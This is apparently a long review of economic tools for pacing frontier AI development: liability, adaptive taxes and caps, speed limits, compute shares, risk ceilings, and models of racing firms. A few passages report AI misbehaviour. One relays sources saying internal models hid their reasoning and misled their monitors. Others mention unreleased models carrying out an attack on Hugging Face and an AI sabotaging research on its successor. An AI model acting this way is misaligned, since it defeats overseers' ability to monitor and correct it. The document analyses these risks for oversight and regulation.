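The more confident the developer becomes that it won't cause an accident, the more money it must stand to lose before it acts cautiously, because it thinks it is less likely to have to pay. Growing optimism and limited assets therefore make each other more dangerous. A firm that could pay for the damage from a modest accident might still ignore the risk of one that would cost many times what it owns.

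Insurance could help if the law required developers to insure against harm that exceeds their assets. The premium would act as an upfront tax, and the insurer would estimate the risk instead of the government. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) examines whether insurers can correct the incentives of firms that could not pay for the harm they cause, and whether the frontier AI industry is too big to fail. It seems doubtful that an insurer could pay for a catastrophe costing trillions of dollars. If developers expected a government rescue, the threat of bankruptcy would deter them even less.

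Liability also comes too late for some harms. In the 2025 revision, Koh and Sanguanmoo object that the government can charge for a technology's true effects only after someone has developed it far enough to reveal them, which is what regulation of a dangerous technology should prevent. Charges for smaller incidents would come earlier, but they would discourage a catastrophe only if the same precautions prevented both.

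Whether to charge before or after the harm depends on why the developer and the regulator disagree. A payment after the harm relies on the developer's judgement of the danger, which helps if the developer has better information and hurts if it is merely optimistic. A tax in advance relies on the regulator's judgement. It also works better in Guerreiro and colleagues' model when a developer can never pay more than its sales revenue. The tax still leads to the right decision about full release, because it takes all the revenue whenever the expected harm exceeds that revenue. But the developer tests on too many people, since it pays less than the full cost of the test and keeps the benefit of the information. Payments after the harm lead to the wrong decisions about both testing and release, while the two-stage rule still works.

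A cap can make liability effective again by limiting how much harm a developer can do. In the illustration, a cap at level 4 would limit the extra harm to 16. A developer able to pay 16 would then pay for all of that harm at any level the law allowed, and if it stopped below the cap, it would stop where the regulator would want. Koh and Sanguanmoo show that their analysis still applies when liability covers only part of the harm, but they leave the best combination of liability, fee and cap to future work.

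## Rules that change with observed progress

The taxes and caps described so far mostly stay where the regulator first sets them, even if AI turns out to be much safer or more dangerous than expected. Under an adaptive rule, the regulator announces what it will watch, such as test results, incidents or the speed of progress, and how it will adjust the tax or cap in response. Either a tax or a cap can be adaptive, so whether to adapt is a separate question from which of the two to use.

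### What better information is worth

In the two-firm example, let *a* be 10 and suppose the harm to outsiders is equally likely to be 0 or 6 per unit, instead of 3. A regulator who never learns which would set a tax of 7 or a cap of 3, and expected welfare is 9 under both.

Suppose the regulator learns the harm before choosing the rule. If the harm is 0, it sets a tax of 4 or a cap of 6, and welfare is 36. If the harm is 6, it sets a tax of 10 or a cap of 0, and welfare is 0. Average welfare is 18, which is 9 higher than without the information, whether the regulator uses a tax or a cap.

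Real evidence is less clear. Suppose rapid progress suggests high harm and slow progress suggests low harm, and that this signal is right 75 percent of the time. Expected harm is then 4.5 after rapid progress and 1.5 after slow progress. The regulator sets a tax of 8.5 or 5.5, and expected welfare is 11.25. In general, a signal that is right with probability q adds

9 × (2q − 1)²

to expected welfare. A signal that is right 90 percent of the time adds 5.8, but one that is right 60 percent of the time adds less than 0.4.

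A regulator can also trust a signal too much. If it treated the 75 percent signal as certain and moved the tax between 4 and 10, expected welfare would be 9, no better than if it never changed the tax.

Taxes and caps still differ in the usual way when the regulator is also unsure what research is worth to the firms. In the next table, *a* is either 9 or 11, as in the earlier comparison, and only the firms know which.

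| Rule | Expected welfare if it never changes | Expected welfare if the regulator learns the harm first |
|---|---|---|
| Tax | 10 | 18.75 |
| Cap | 9 | 18 |

Learning the harm is worth about nine times as much here as choosing the better instrument.

### Caps that move with the regulator's knowledge

The form of the rule matters more when a developer keeps learning things that the regulator cannot see. Koh and Sanguanmoo extend their model of a lone developer to a regulator who also learns as the technology advances. In the 2024 version of *Robust Technology Regulation*, they prove (Theorem 3) that the regulator gets the best worst-case guarantee by combining the fixed fee described earlier with a cap that it adjusts as its own beliefs change.

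In the earlier illustration, both sides are 75 percent confident that the technology is beneficial, the cap is 2 and the guarantee is 1. Suppose the regulator can run its own test once the technology reaches level 1, and the test detects half of all harmful technologies. If it detects a danger, the cap stays at 1. If it doesn't, the regulator's confidence rises to 86 percent and the cap rises to 5. The guarantee increases to 2.75. With a perfect test, the cap would be either 1 or 10 and the guarantee would be 14.25.

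The regulator has to look ahead to set such a cap. It allows some research partly to learn from the results, and allows more if it expects to learn more. A developer can't get the cap raised by claiming to have good news. The theorem also assumes that the regulator knows how reliable its own tests are, and that the developer knows everything the regulator knows.

### Speed limits

In that model, learning comes from advancing the technology. *Technology Speed Limits*, which Koh and Sanguanmoo published in 2026, adds learning by waiting. While a developer holds the technology at one level, a side effect that takes years to develop may appear, or researchers may work out what causes it. Advancing is risky because nobody can undo it, while waiting delays the technology's benefits.

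The regulator in this model sets a highest permitted level for each date. The developer pays nothing at or below that level and may not exceed it. The limit never falls, but how fast it rises depends on what the regulator has learned. To find the limit, the regulator works out what it would do if it controlled the technology itself, which means choosing the levels ℓ₁, ℓ₂ and so on that maximise the expected value of

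V(μ₁, ℓ₁) + βV(μ₂, ℓ₂) + β²V(μ₃, ℓ₃) + …

Here V is the regulator's expected payoff in one period, μ is the probability that the technology is beneficial, and β is how much next period's payoff counts compared with this period's.

A two-year version of the earlier illustration, again with invented numbers, shows how the limit depends on the kind of learning. The developer and the regulator now receive the earlier payoffs each year, and β is 0.9. An unregulated developer would go straight to level 10, and expected welfare would be −38. If nobody could learn, the best limit would be 1 in both years, and expected welfare would be about 0.5.

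Suppose instead that everyone will know after a year whether the technology is safe. The best limit for the first year is then only about 0.3. In the second year, the limit rises to 10 if the technology is safe and stays the same otherwise. Expected welfare is 6.8. The first-year limit is low because a harmful technology would do damage in both years, while a safe one would lose only a year of its benefits.

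The regulator sets a higher limit if it learns nothing by waiting. Suppose it learns the truth at the end of the first year only if the technology has reached level 2. It would then permit level 2, twice what it would allow if it could not learn at all, and expected welfare would be 5.4.

Koh and Sanguanmoo prove that, under the speed limit, the regulator is always at least as well off, on average, as if it had controlled the technology itself. This holds however the developer learns, provided the developer is at least as willing to take risks as the regulator. A developer might stay below the limit because it has bad news or wants to keep its options open in case bad news comes. The more cautious regulator also benefits from that restraint. If the developer in the example privately knew from the start whether the technology was harmful, it would not develop a harmful one at all, and expected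 welfare would rise from 6.8 to 7.0.

A flat tax can come close to this result but is much more fragile. With a yearly charge of 0.23 per unit of technology level, a developer with no private information would wait to learn whether the technology was safe, and expected welfare would be 6.75. But if the developer could first run the private safety test from the earlier illustration, and the technology passed, the developer would be 80 percent confident that it was safe, pay the charge and go straight to level 10. Expected welfare would be about −25. A charge of 0.9 would prevent this, but it would permanently keep out a developer who stood to gain only 0.8 per unit from a safe technology.

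### Would the regulator keep its word?

A rule is much less effective if everyone expects the regulator to abandon it. Koh and Sanguanmoo call a rule time-consistent if the regulator never reaches a point where another rule would do at least as well with every possible developer and better with some.

A rule can fail this test in several ways. A developer might speed up or stop to influence the next version of the rule. The regulator might rule out some possibilities as it learns, and then have no reason to keep a provision that guarded against them. Or the technology might reach a level at which the original plan is no longer worth carrying out.

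Koh and Sanguanmoo prove that the speed limit is the only time-consistent rule that offers the best guarantee against both unknown learning and unknown preferences. Any rule with that guarantee must prohibit levels above the limit. It could pay the developer a bonus for reaching the limit, but it can't make reaching the limit cost more than stopping short, because a developer with little at stake would then give up worthwhile research.

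The regulator would later regret the bonus. In the two-year example, a developer who knew the technology was harmful would lose about 0.55 by taking it to the first-year limit, but a bonus of 1 would persuade the developer to do so anyway. The regulator would do better to cancel the bonus, and removing every such payment leaves only the plain speed limit.

These results depend on what the regulator wants. Unlike the 2024 model, this one leaves taxes and subsidies out of regulator welfare, so revenue gives the regulator no reason to keep a tax. A government that needed the money might have such a reason. As in the 2024 model, there is a single developer rather than a race, and nobody can evade the limit. The model also assumes a known final date and, for the uniqueness result, a finite number of technology levels.

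The rule also limits the level at each date but not the size of a single advance, so a developer that had held back for three years could jump straight to the current limit. If large jumps are dangerous in themselves, as in Gan's account of step hazard, the regulator would need to limit those too.

Koh and Sanguanmoo note that their analysis can include safety research by letting a harmful technology become safe over time, though this is less likely at higher levels. Waiting then has a second benefit, which the best speed limit takes into account. They leave open where the limits should be, who should decide and how anyone would enforce them.

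### When waiting teaches

A regulator who relaxes a rule as time passes assumes that time alone provides evidence. Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, work out what follows from that assumption. In their model, each sector can switch from an old technology to a new one that improves faster. The new technology might cause a disaster. If it does, some of the sectors using it can't switch back, and the damage is proportional to how capable the technology has become.

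Society can learn whether a disaster is coming only by waiting. In the main example, there is initially a 20 percent chance that one is coming, and if so, it would take 20 years on average to arrive. If nothing has happened after 20 years, the chance falls to about 8 percent, and after 40 years to about 3 percent.

The best policy is to adopt the technology slowly at first and faster later. Full adoption takes about 40 years if the new technology grows by 2.6 percent a year, and almost 60 years if it grows by 3.8 percent. Faster growth lengthens adoption because a disaster does more damage when capability has grown more, and because a short delay gives up little of the benefit when most of it lies far in the future.

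To bring firms into line, Acemoglu and Lensman propose a tax on using the new technology before any disaster. For each sector it equals

μ × λ × η × (δ − γ) × Q / (ρ − g)

In this formula, μ is the chance that a disaster is coming, λ is how quickly it would arrive, and η is the chance that the sector couldn't switch back. The damage to others is (δ − γ) × Q, where Q is the technology's capability. ρ is the discount rate, and g is capability's growth rate.

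This adaptive tax rises by g a year as capability grows and falls by λ(1 − μ) a year as years without a disaster make society more confident. In the slower-growing example, a sector whose disaster would cost others as much as the sector produces would start with a tax of 36 percent of its output. The tax would fall to 15 percent after 20 quiet years and 6 percent after 40. If a disaster would instead take 50 years on average to arrive, quiet years would be weaker evidence of safety, and the tax per sector would at first rise by about 1 percent a year.

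The formula as it stands can't supply a tax rate for frontier AI. It makes sense only if g is below the discount rate, which is 4 percent in the example. It also applies to businesses adopting a technology rather than to frontier research, which a firm can do without any outside business using the results.

A single tax rate for every sector can delay adoption everywhere, but the first firms to adopt will still be those with the least to lose themselves, even if they endanger others most. Acemoglu and Lensman therefore suggest also barring the most dangerous uses until the risk of disaster is low enough.

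### When use teaches

Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, argues that the case for delaying AI adoption depends on how people learn about its harms. In his two-period model, society chooses what share of the economy will use AI in the first period. If AI is harmful, the chance of discovering this before the second period equals that share, so a society that doesn't use AI learns nothing from waiting.

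The table shows the best share in the first period, calculated from the payoffs in Gans's model with invented numbers. In this example, using AI everywhere brings a benefit of 1 per period and does damage of 4 if the AI is harmful, and the second period counts 0.9 as much as the first. In the last column, laboratory tests find half of harmful systems without anyone using them.

| Chance that AI is harmful | Nobody can learn | Use teaches, and society can stop | Use teaches, but society can't stop | Tests teach, but society can't stop |
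|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 100% | 100% | 69% | 0% |
| 26% | 0% | 100% | 47% | 0% |
| 35% | 0% | 100% | 0% | 0% |

If the chance of harm is 35 percent, using AI immediately produces an expected loss of 0.4 in the first period. That loss is worth accepting if society can stop using AI later, because the expected gain in the second period is about 0.6. If society can't stop, it is better not to start. Tests that can find the harm in advance strengthen the case for waiting, even when the expected gain from using AI immediately looks positive.

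Which column fits frontier AI depends on what a company is doing. It can withdraw a chatbot, but not a discovery that its rivals have copied or a model that someone has stolen. Frontier research therefore looks closer to the last two columns than to the second. However, Gans points out that laboratory tests may miss harms that depend on how people respond, such as the wider effects of a social media algorithm.

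Experience since 2023 offers some support for learning by doing. In March that year, an open letter asked AI companies to pause training more powerful systems for at least six months. Koh and Sanguanmoo write that the request seems premature in hindsight, because more powerful systems have not done significant harm and building them has taught people a great deal. But continuing can turn out well even if the risk was real, and the lessons from those systems may not apply to much stronger ones.

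### Measuring progress

An adaptive rule needs a measure of progress, and the best recent attempt at one shows how much the answer can vary. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, sent staff into Anthropic from August to October 2026 to measure how much AI was speeding up the company's research. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) drew on non-public internal data.

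According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR estimated that Anthropic's scores on a combined index of benchmarks had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. Other reasonable ways of analysing the data gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the estimate was 1.4.

Suppose a law cut each firm's research compute as its research sped up, so that progress stayed at its old pace, and suppose progress was proportional to compute. Using the main estimate of the speedup, the cap would be 53 percent of the firm's original compute, but it would be 91 percent at the low end of the range and 34 percent at the high end. With billions of dollars at stake, firms would fight the choice of statistical method in court.

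Simpler measures, such as code output and staff surveys, are worse. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that a typical engineer at the company merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. The company says this is "almost certainly an overstatement" of the productivity gain, because the measure counts lines of code and ignores their quality. In a May review of an earlier Anthropic risk report, METR (2026) concluded that a survey of how employees used AI provided little evidence about the overall risk, partly because of its sample size and how it framed its questions.

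Independent tests of finished models avoid some of these problems, but the tests are becoming too easy. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) found in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the length of tasks public models can complete with a 50% success rate is doubling about every 3.6 months. On new and harder tasks, that length is now up to 27 hours. Evaluators need ever longer tasks to tell one model from the next, and must pay skilled people to do the same tasks for comparison.

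### Hidden models and convenient reports

A regulator that watched only public models would miss the most advanced ones. For *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, Mills (2026) spoke to more than two dozen people familiar with debates inside the two companies. They said both companies have unreleased models far more powerful than any they have released, and that employees are discussing whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only. If the companies did that, an adaptive tax based on public releases would stop rising even if their research sped up.

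Such a tax would also reward them for it. An Anthropic spokesperson told Mills that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe", and the attack on Hugging Face supports this, since unreleased models carried it out. The regulator therefore needs to measure what companies have, including what they use only for their own research.

When a company is near a threshold, its own reports may not reliably show whether it has crossed it. In its public risk report in August, Anthropic put the speed-up of its research from AI at less than a factor of two. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that Anthropic was less sure in the private version and called it plausible that it had exceeded that factor. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of the private report's indicators. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed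 that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

Nothing suggests that Anthropic slanted its report to avoid a penalty, and no tax depended on what it reported. If a tax had, the temptation to do so would have been considerable. In the two-firm example, suppose harm differs between firms and one firm hides evidence that its harm is 6, and so pays a tax of 4 instead of 10. That firm gains 18, and total welfare falls by 18. If inspectors caught one such firm in ten, the fine would have to exceed 180 to deter it.

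A firm could also change the timing of its results without lying. If the regulator reset the tax every January, a firm might postpone a revealing test until February and pay the lower rate for most of another year. Requiring tests at fixed amounts of training compute would make such delays harder.

Outside evaluators can reduce the problem if companies give them access. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* covered AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, which shows that rival companies will accept the same evaluator. In the later assessment, METR disclosed that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it was removing confidential information that could speed up other developers. A regulator, like METR, could see such evidence without publishing it, but the public would then have to trust the regulator's interpretation.

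### Slow regulators

Even an accurate measure is of little use if it arrives late. If the length of tasks that models can complete doubles every 3.6 months, it grows about tenfold between annual reviews of a cap. METR published its assessment of Anthropic 12 weeks after starting work, and at that rate task length would grow by about 70 percent in that time.

Delay has the same effect as a less reliable signal. In the two-firm example, suppose the regulator measures the harm perfectly, but there is a 25 percent chance that the harm will have changed by the time the new tax takes effect. The measurement is then right only 75 percent of the time and loses three quarters of its value.

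The disadvantage grows as progress speeds up. Redwood Research's *How useful is the information you get* makes this point about people who work inside AI companies. If they know things two months before outsiders, that lead gives them more information when AI is advancing faster. At the current pace, the length of tasks AI can complete grows by about 47 percent in two months.

A tax could respond faster if the law contained a formula that changed the rate automatically with each new measurement. But legislators would have to choose the formula in advance, and it couldn't respond to evidence that nobody had foreseen. Letting an agency set the rate would solve that problem, but companies could then lobby the agency at every reset.

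### Pressure to relax the rule

The two-firm example suggests what firms would lobby for. When the tax is 10, neither firm does any research and both earn zero. If the government cut the tax to 4 for both, each would lose 6, because its rival would do research too. But if only one firm got the cut, it would gain 18. Individual exemptions may therefore threaten an adaptive tax more than an industry campaign for lower rates, at least when rivalry is this strong.

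The treasury could also be a source of pressure. In this example, a tax of 4 raises 48 and a tax of 10 raises nothing, so the government would lose all revenue from the tax when the evidence called for the higher rate. A finance ministry that relied on the money would have a reason to doubt the evidence. An adaptive cap doesn't create this conflict unless the government sells permits. Koh and Sanguanmoo rule out this conflict by assuming that the regulator doesn't value revenue, so their result on time-consistency doesn't address it.

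### Harm that gives no warning

Adaptive rules work only if evidence of danger arrives before the disaster. Acemoglu and Lensman treat each year without a disaster as a reason to lower the tax as a share of output. That is correct in their model, where the disaster would arrive at the same rate whatever society did, but it can be badly wrong if the danger depends on how capable AI becomes.

Suppose there is a 50 percent chance that AI has no catastrophic threshold, and otherwise the threshold is equally likely to lie anywhere between levels 0 and 100. Nothing goes wrong until AI crosses it.

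| Level reached safely | Chance that there is no threshold | Risk from the next level |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0.50% |
| 60 | 71% | 0.71% |
| 90 | 91% | 0.91% |

Each safe advance is evidence that AI may have no threshold, but it also raises the risk from the next level, as in the earlier example. A regulator who cut the tax as confidence grew would make research cheaper as the next level became more dangerous.

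Tests could provide the missing warning, but only if a dangerous model behaves dangerously while evaluators are watching. Some of Mills's sources said that the most advanced internal models have concealed their reasoning or produced misleading explanations for the people monitoring them. If so, clean test results would be weaker evidence of safety than they seemed. The regulator could require positive evidence of safety, such as a demonstrated method of controlling a stronger model, before raising a cap or cutting a tax, and never do either just because time had passed.

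### A tax indexed to capability

A tax that rose with a model's measured capability would depend on the same benchmarks, reports and inspections as an adaptive cap, so it would have the same errors and delays. It could still avoid the worst outcomes of a flat tax. Koh and Sanguanmoo's 2024 paper shows that a tax that rises steeply enough puts a limit on the regulator's losses, because even an optimistic developer will stop at some point.

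In the earlier one-period illustration, with revenue left out of welfare, the best cap is level 1. A charge that starts at zero and rises by 0.5 with each level would also make a developer with no news stop at level 1. The table compares expected welfare when the developer does all its learning before it starts.

| What the developer learns | Cap at level 1 | Rising charge |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.25 | 0.25 |
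| Whether the technology passes the private safety test | 0.38 | 0.41 |
| The truth | 0.75 | 1.50 |

The rising charge does better when the developer has good information, because a confident developer can pay to go further, but never beyond level 2. The cap does better when the regulator misjudges what the developer stands to gain. If the developer had three times as much at stake, it would go to level 3 under the charge even with no news, and expected welfare would be −0.75, compared with 0.25 under the cap.

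Small measurement errors also matter less if the tax rises gradually. If the tax jumped from 4 to 10 when a firm's research speed reached twice its old rate, a firm that reported 1.97 instead of 2 would save 6 on every unit of research. If the tax rose by 0.1 for every hundredth, the same firm would save 0.3. The regulator could also tighten a cap gradually. But every firm can lower its tax bill by reporting less progress than it has made, whereas only firms that want to exceed a cap have a reason to lie under one.

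## Risk ceilings, compute shares and mutual restraint

Under a tax on research, the regulator can't be sure when a dangerous capability will arrive or how much risk firms will take before then. Other rules fix the date or the risk but leave something else uncertain. Firms might hold back without any rule if each can see what the others are doing and expects them to hold back too.

### Four pacing rules

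The AI Futures Project suggests four rules for US companies, starting with the easiest to set up. The first is a temporary pause on training new frontier models, which companies could observe by using all their compute to serve outside customers. However, they might rush to generate training data before the pause, and their engineers could still make existing models cheaper to run.

The second rule requires companies to devote minimum shares of their compute to certain uses, for example 70 percent to serving customers and 25 percent to safety research, which leaves at most 5 percent for capability research. Inspectors would struggle to tell safety research from capability research, so companies would have to publish the code and results of their safety work. A company that disguised capability research as safety research would then pay for the chips and give the discovery to its rivals. But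 a company might keep its best algorithms out of its safety experiments to avoid revealing them. The AI Futures Project would start with a safety share of about 5 percent while regulators worked out how much to make public.

Under the third rule, companies could use an AI model for AI research only if it had finished training at least nine months earlier. This would slow research most when AI is improving quickly. It would also delay when an AI system could sabotage the research that produces its successor. Inspectors would have to decide which uses of a model count as AI research.

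The fourth rule limits risk directly. Outside assessors with the same access as employees would estimate each company's chance of causing an existential catastrophe, and the government would cap it at, for example, 1 percent a month. By comparison, US aviation regulators allow a one-in-a-billion chance of catastrophic failure per flight hour. A risk limit encourages companies to adopt anything that makes AI safer, including slower models whose reasoning people can read. But companies would press the assessors for lower estimates, and a government could use high estimates to punish a company it disliked.

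The AI Futures Project includes taxes in a longer list of possible mechanisms but does not develop one.

| Tool | What it fixes | What stays uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Tax on research | The price of research | How much research firms do, when capability arrives and how much risk they create |
| Pause | A period without new frontier models | How much safer AI is when research resumes |
| Compute shares | How firms divide their compute | Risk, and arrival dates if firms buy more compute |
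| Lagged research models | The age of the AI that helps with research | Risk, and how far the lag slows research |
| Risk ceiling | The highest assessed risk per month | How long development takes |
| Mutual restraint | Nothing | Whether each firm holds back |

Compute shares also raise the price of research. Under the 70 and 25 percent minimums, a company that wants one more unit of compute for capability research must buy 20 units: one for the research, five for safety and 14 for customers. If revenue from customers exactly covers the cost of their 14 units, the company pays for six units to use one for capability research, as it would under a 500 percent tax. The extra money funds safety research, whereas a tax would send it to the treasury. Gan acknowledges that a rich company could still buy enough compute to regain its old speed.

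### Limiting both risk and delay

A strict risk ceiling might delay AI for years, so a government worried about a foreign rival would also want a limit on delay. In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, Gan shows that a regulator can guarantee both only if safety research is productive enough.

The main example again has an 18-month takeoff and a 75 percent chance of catastrophe at full speed. The ceiling limits the industry's hazard to 4.9 percent a month, or about 1.6 percent for each of three companies. No capability level may arrive more than 12 months late, because a rival would need about a year to catch up. Development can therefore last at most 30 months.

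Without safety research, simply operating the final model would create a hazard of 2.82 a month, high enough that a catastrophe would probably happen within weeks. That is about 57 times the ceiling, so safety research has to reduce it by that factor. The minimum time in months is

T = ln(2.82/0.0492) / (0.236 × a) = 17.2/a

where 0.236 is how much safety knowledge grows each month if all compute goes into safety research, and a is the productivity of that research relative to the main example. Because T cannot exceed 30, a must be at least 0.57. If it is lower, no rule can keep both promises.

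Meeting that minimum would leave no compute for building the model, so Gan constructs a policy that also allows development. The firm spends the first 12 months entirely on safety research, then follows its original development path a year late. Its compute has quadrupled by then, so research that would have used half of its compute a year earlier needs only an eighth, and the rest goes to safety. Under this policy, the firm keeps both promises if a is at least 0.69. Gan leaves open whether another policy could work for values of a between 0.57 and 0.69.

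At 0.69, the policy reduces the probability of catastrophe to 8 percent, compared with 75 percent at full speed. This comparison understates the improvement because the 75 percent figure is based on more productive safety research. Customers receive nothing for 30 months and lose 13 percent of the value they would have received over five years. The five-year loss is fairly small because the firm has far more compute by the time full service resumes, but few companies could survive 30 months without customers.

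With better evidence about safety research, the firm can meet the guarantee while giving up less service to customers. If the regulator knows that a is at least 1, the firm can work only on safety for 7.5 months and then devote 21 percent of its compute to research, 40 percent to safety and 39 percent to customers. This reduces services over five years by 4.1 percent and, if a is exactly 1, leaves an 8 percent chance of catastrophe.

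Nobody has measured the value of a. The policy also relies on lessons from early models applying to later ones. If half of those lessons stopped being useful as capability rose, the policy would need safety research to be more productive than in the main example.

The monthly ceiling alone still allows a high total risk. A firm that stayed exactly at 4.9 percent a month for 30 months would create a 77 percent chance of catastrophe. The 8 percent figure comes from doing safety research early, which keeps the hazard far below the ceiling for most of the period. A regulator concerned with total risk could instead set a risk budget for the whole period.

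### If safety research disappoints

When safety research is less productive than expected, a risk ceiling leads to more delay, while fixed compute shares lead to more risk. Gan sets each rule to delay AI by a year in the main example. The ceiling delays it by 25 months if productivity is half what was expected, and by 52 months if it is a quarter. Fixed shares still delay it by a year in both cases.

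The differences are starkest if safety research achieves nothing:

| Rule | Longest delay to any capability level | Change in probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| 7.7% of compute for research | 12 months | +5.4 points |
| Research models 21 months old | 12 months | +16.8 points |
| 12-month pause at the start | 12 months | −4.7 points |
| Risk ceiling | No limit: the firm can never finish | Depends on how long the firm operates the models it has |

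Slower research adds risk here because, as before, delay without learning only prolongs the danger. The lag adds the most risk because it slows firms most near the end, when their models are most dangerous. The early pause reduces risk because firms wait with a relatively safe model and then use their larger stock of compute to move through the dangerous levels faster. Gan assumes the danger from each advance does not depend on how fast the firm makes it. If rapid progress were itself dangerous, catching up quickly could add risk.

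A tax would leave both delay and risk uncertain. If firms found that safety research was not working, they might speed up or slow down, depending on what they stood to lose. The regulator would learn the result only afterwards.

Extra safety work need not delay AI. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, considers a firm that moves compute from customers to safety work, mostly early on, and leaves capability research unchanged. If customers give up 11.5 percent of the services they would have received during the takeoff, the probability of catastrophe falls from 75 to 51 percent. In the case where the probability starts at 25 percent, it falls to 14 percent. But this firm cannot increase its capability research, whereas Gan's racing firms respond to stricter safety requirements by speeding up. Reserving a minimum share of compute for customers would limit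 that response.

### Charging for risk

A government could tax the assessors' estimate of risk instead of capping it. Under a 1 percent ceiling, a company has no legal reason to reduce its risk from 1 percent to 0.5 percent, while a tax would reward every reduction.

The full Pigouvian rate, however, would be more than any AI company could pay. If a catastrophe would cost $100 trillion, the made-up figure used earlier, a company creating a 1 percent risk each month would owe $1 trillion a month. The tax would in practice be a ban, whereas a 1 percent ceiling would let the same company create that risk without paying anything.

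Disagreement among assessors would also matter more under a tax. If one assessor put the monthly risk at 1 percent and another at 0.01 percent, the company would owe $1 trillion by the first estimate and $10 billion by the second. Under the ceiling, the company could operate with either estimate.

### When firms restrain each other

In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh ask when two firms would hold back without a government rule. Their model has a rising safety threshold. A pacing firm stays level with the threshold, while a racing firm advances at full speed.

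Suppose a racing firm gains one unit of capability a year and the threshold rises by half a unit a year. Each unit the firm gains raises its profit by 40 percent and cuts its rival's by 10 percent. These numbers are invented, and the growth compounds continuously.

Each firm's profit grows 15 percentage points a year faster if both race than if both pace. When the hazard above the threshold is less than 15 percent a year, the extra growth outweighs the danger for both firms. Either firm can get at least the payoff from both racing by racing itself, whatever the other does, so pacing cannot last.

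A firm loses more by slowing down if it expects its rival to race regardless. While it leads, it loses 20 points of growth for each year it paces. If the hazard exceeds 20 percent, the firm still does better by pacing, so permanent racing is not an equilibrium. If the hazard is between 15 and 20 percent, firms may either race or pace, depending on what each expects the other to do.

The width of this middle region depends on how much each firm's progress hurts its rival. If progress did the rival no harm, the region would disappear. Faster safety research moves the region down. If the threshold rose by 0.8 units a year, the limits would be 6 and 8 percent. Funding safety research can therefore make voluntary pacing possible without making frontier research more expensive.

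Pacing also has to start early. With a discount rate of 35 percent a year and a hazard of 18 percent, Fudenberg and Koh's formulas imply that two evenly matched firms would pause for up to about five months to let safety catch up, but would race if catching up would take longer. The firms in this model count only their own lost profits, so they would hold back more readily if they also cared about the people a disaster would harm.

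### Hidden models

Secrecy makes pacing harder. Fudenberg and Koh suppose that a firm's latest models stay hidden, and create neither profit nor risk, until it deploys them after a fixed lag. A firm can then race in secret and build a lead before its rival can respond. The rival will race once it finds out, but the first firm keeps its lead.

The table applies their formulas to the same invented numbers.

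| Hazard above the threshold, per year | Possible outcomes if capability is visible | Longest lag at which pacing can last |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | Racing | None |
| 15.5% | Racing or pacing | 6 months |
| 16% | Racing or pacing | 13 months |
| 18% | Racing or pacing | 4.3 years |
| 25% | Pacing | Any length |

Secrecy matters most when firms are only just willing to pace. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that evaluators inside each company could shorten the lag by revealing unreleased capabilities. Employees told Mills about powerful unreleased models, which is a practical reason to try this.

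### Slow news and low trust

In *Racing to Ruin*, stopping is permanent and the danger ends once both firms have stopped. Suppose disaster is likely enough that each firm wants to stop if the other does. Both stop at once if they see each other's decisions immediately, but if news takes time, the first firm to stop falls behind while its rival keeps advancing and the danger continues.

Racing forever becomes an equilibrium when the average delay before a firm learns that its rival has stopped exceeds

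(λ − α + β)/(r × α)

Here λ is the hazard, α is how fast a firm's own progress raises its profit, β is how fast its rival's progress lowers that profit, and r is the discount rate. The paper's example has λ = 1, α = 0.5, β = 0.25 and r = 0.1. If time is in years, the critical delay is 15 years, and it is still seven years with a hazard of 0.6. Slow news alone is therefore a weak obstacle to mutual restraint in this example, because both firms badly want the race to end.

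Low trust can do more damage. Suppose each firm thinks its rival might be a type that never stops. The next table uses the same example with an average delay of two years.

| Chance each firm gives its rival of being willing to stop | Outcome |
|---|---|
| Below 8.7% | Both firms race until disaster |
| 8.7% to 17.4% | Willing firms may stop immediately or race until disaster |
| Above 17.4% | Willing firms may stop immediately, and the chance that both race forever is limited |

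If each firm thinks its rival is 50 percent likely to be willing to stop, the chance that two willing firms race forever is at most 4 percent. These trust levels are low because the example assumes an extreme hazard, equivalent to a 63 percent chance of disaster in a year of racing. Firms would need to trust each other more if they thought racing was less dangerous.

Faster news about a rival can make firms less willing to stop, unless the delay becomes short enough. A firm that sees an 8.3 percent chance that its rival is willing to stop may stop immediately if news takes more than about 2.3 years on average. If news is somewhat faster, the firm prefers to keep racing until it has confirmation, so both firms wait for each other and neither stops. Once the delay falls below about seven months, stopping first becomes worthwhile because a willing rival will follow quickly. Evaluators who report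 once a year could therefore do less good than evaluators who report every month.

A real company, however, can restart after stopping. A threat to restart might persuade a rival to hold back, or might keep both firms racing.

### An experimental race

Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, tested how people behave in such a race. Participants played in pairs, each choosing Safe or Unsafe development in every round. Safe moved a player forward one step. Unsafe moved the player 1.5 steps and gave a higher immediate payoff, but raised the player's own chance of a setback after winning or tying the race. The race lasted at least five rounds, after which each further round had a 20 percent chance of being the last.

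The researchers set the maximum chance of a setback at 10, 60 or 90 percent. Their planned comparison of 60 with 90 percent found no significant difference in how often people chose Unsafe. A separate measure of participants' attitudes to risk did not predict their choices either.

The main findings come from unplanned analyses of 2,888 decisions by 338 people. After a rival chose Unsafe, a player's odds of choosing Unsafe were about 1.8 times as high. After both players had chosen Safe, each step a player was ahead reduced those odds by about 26 percent, which fits the idea that people take risks when they fall behind.

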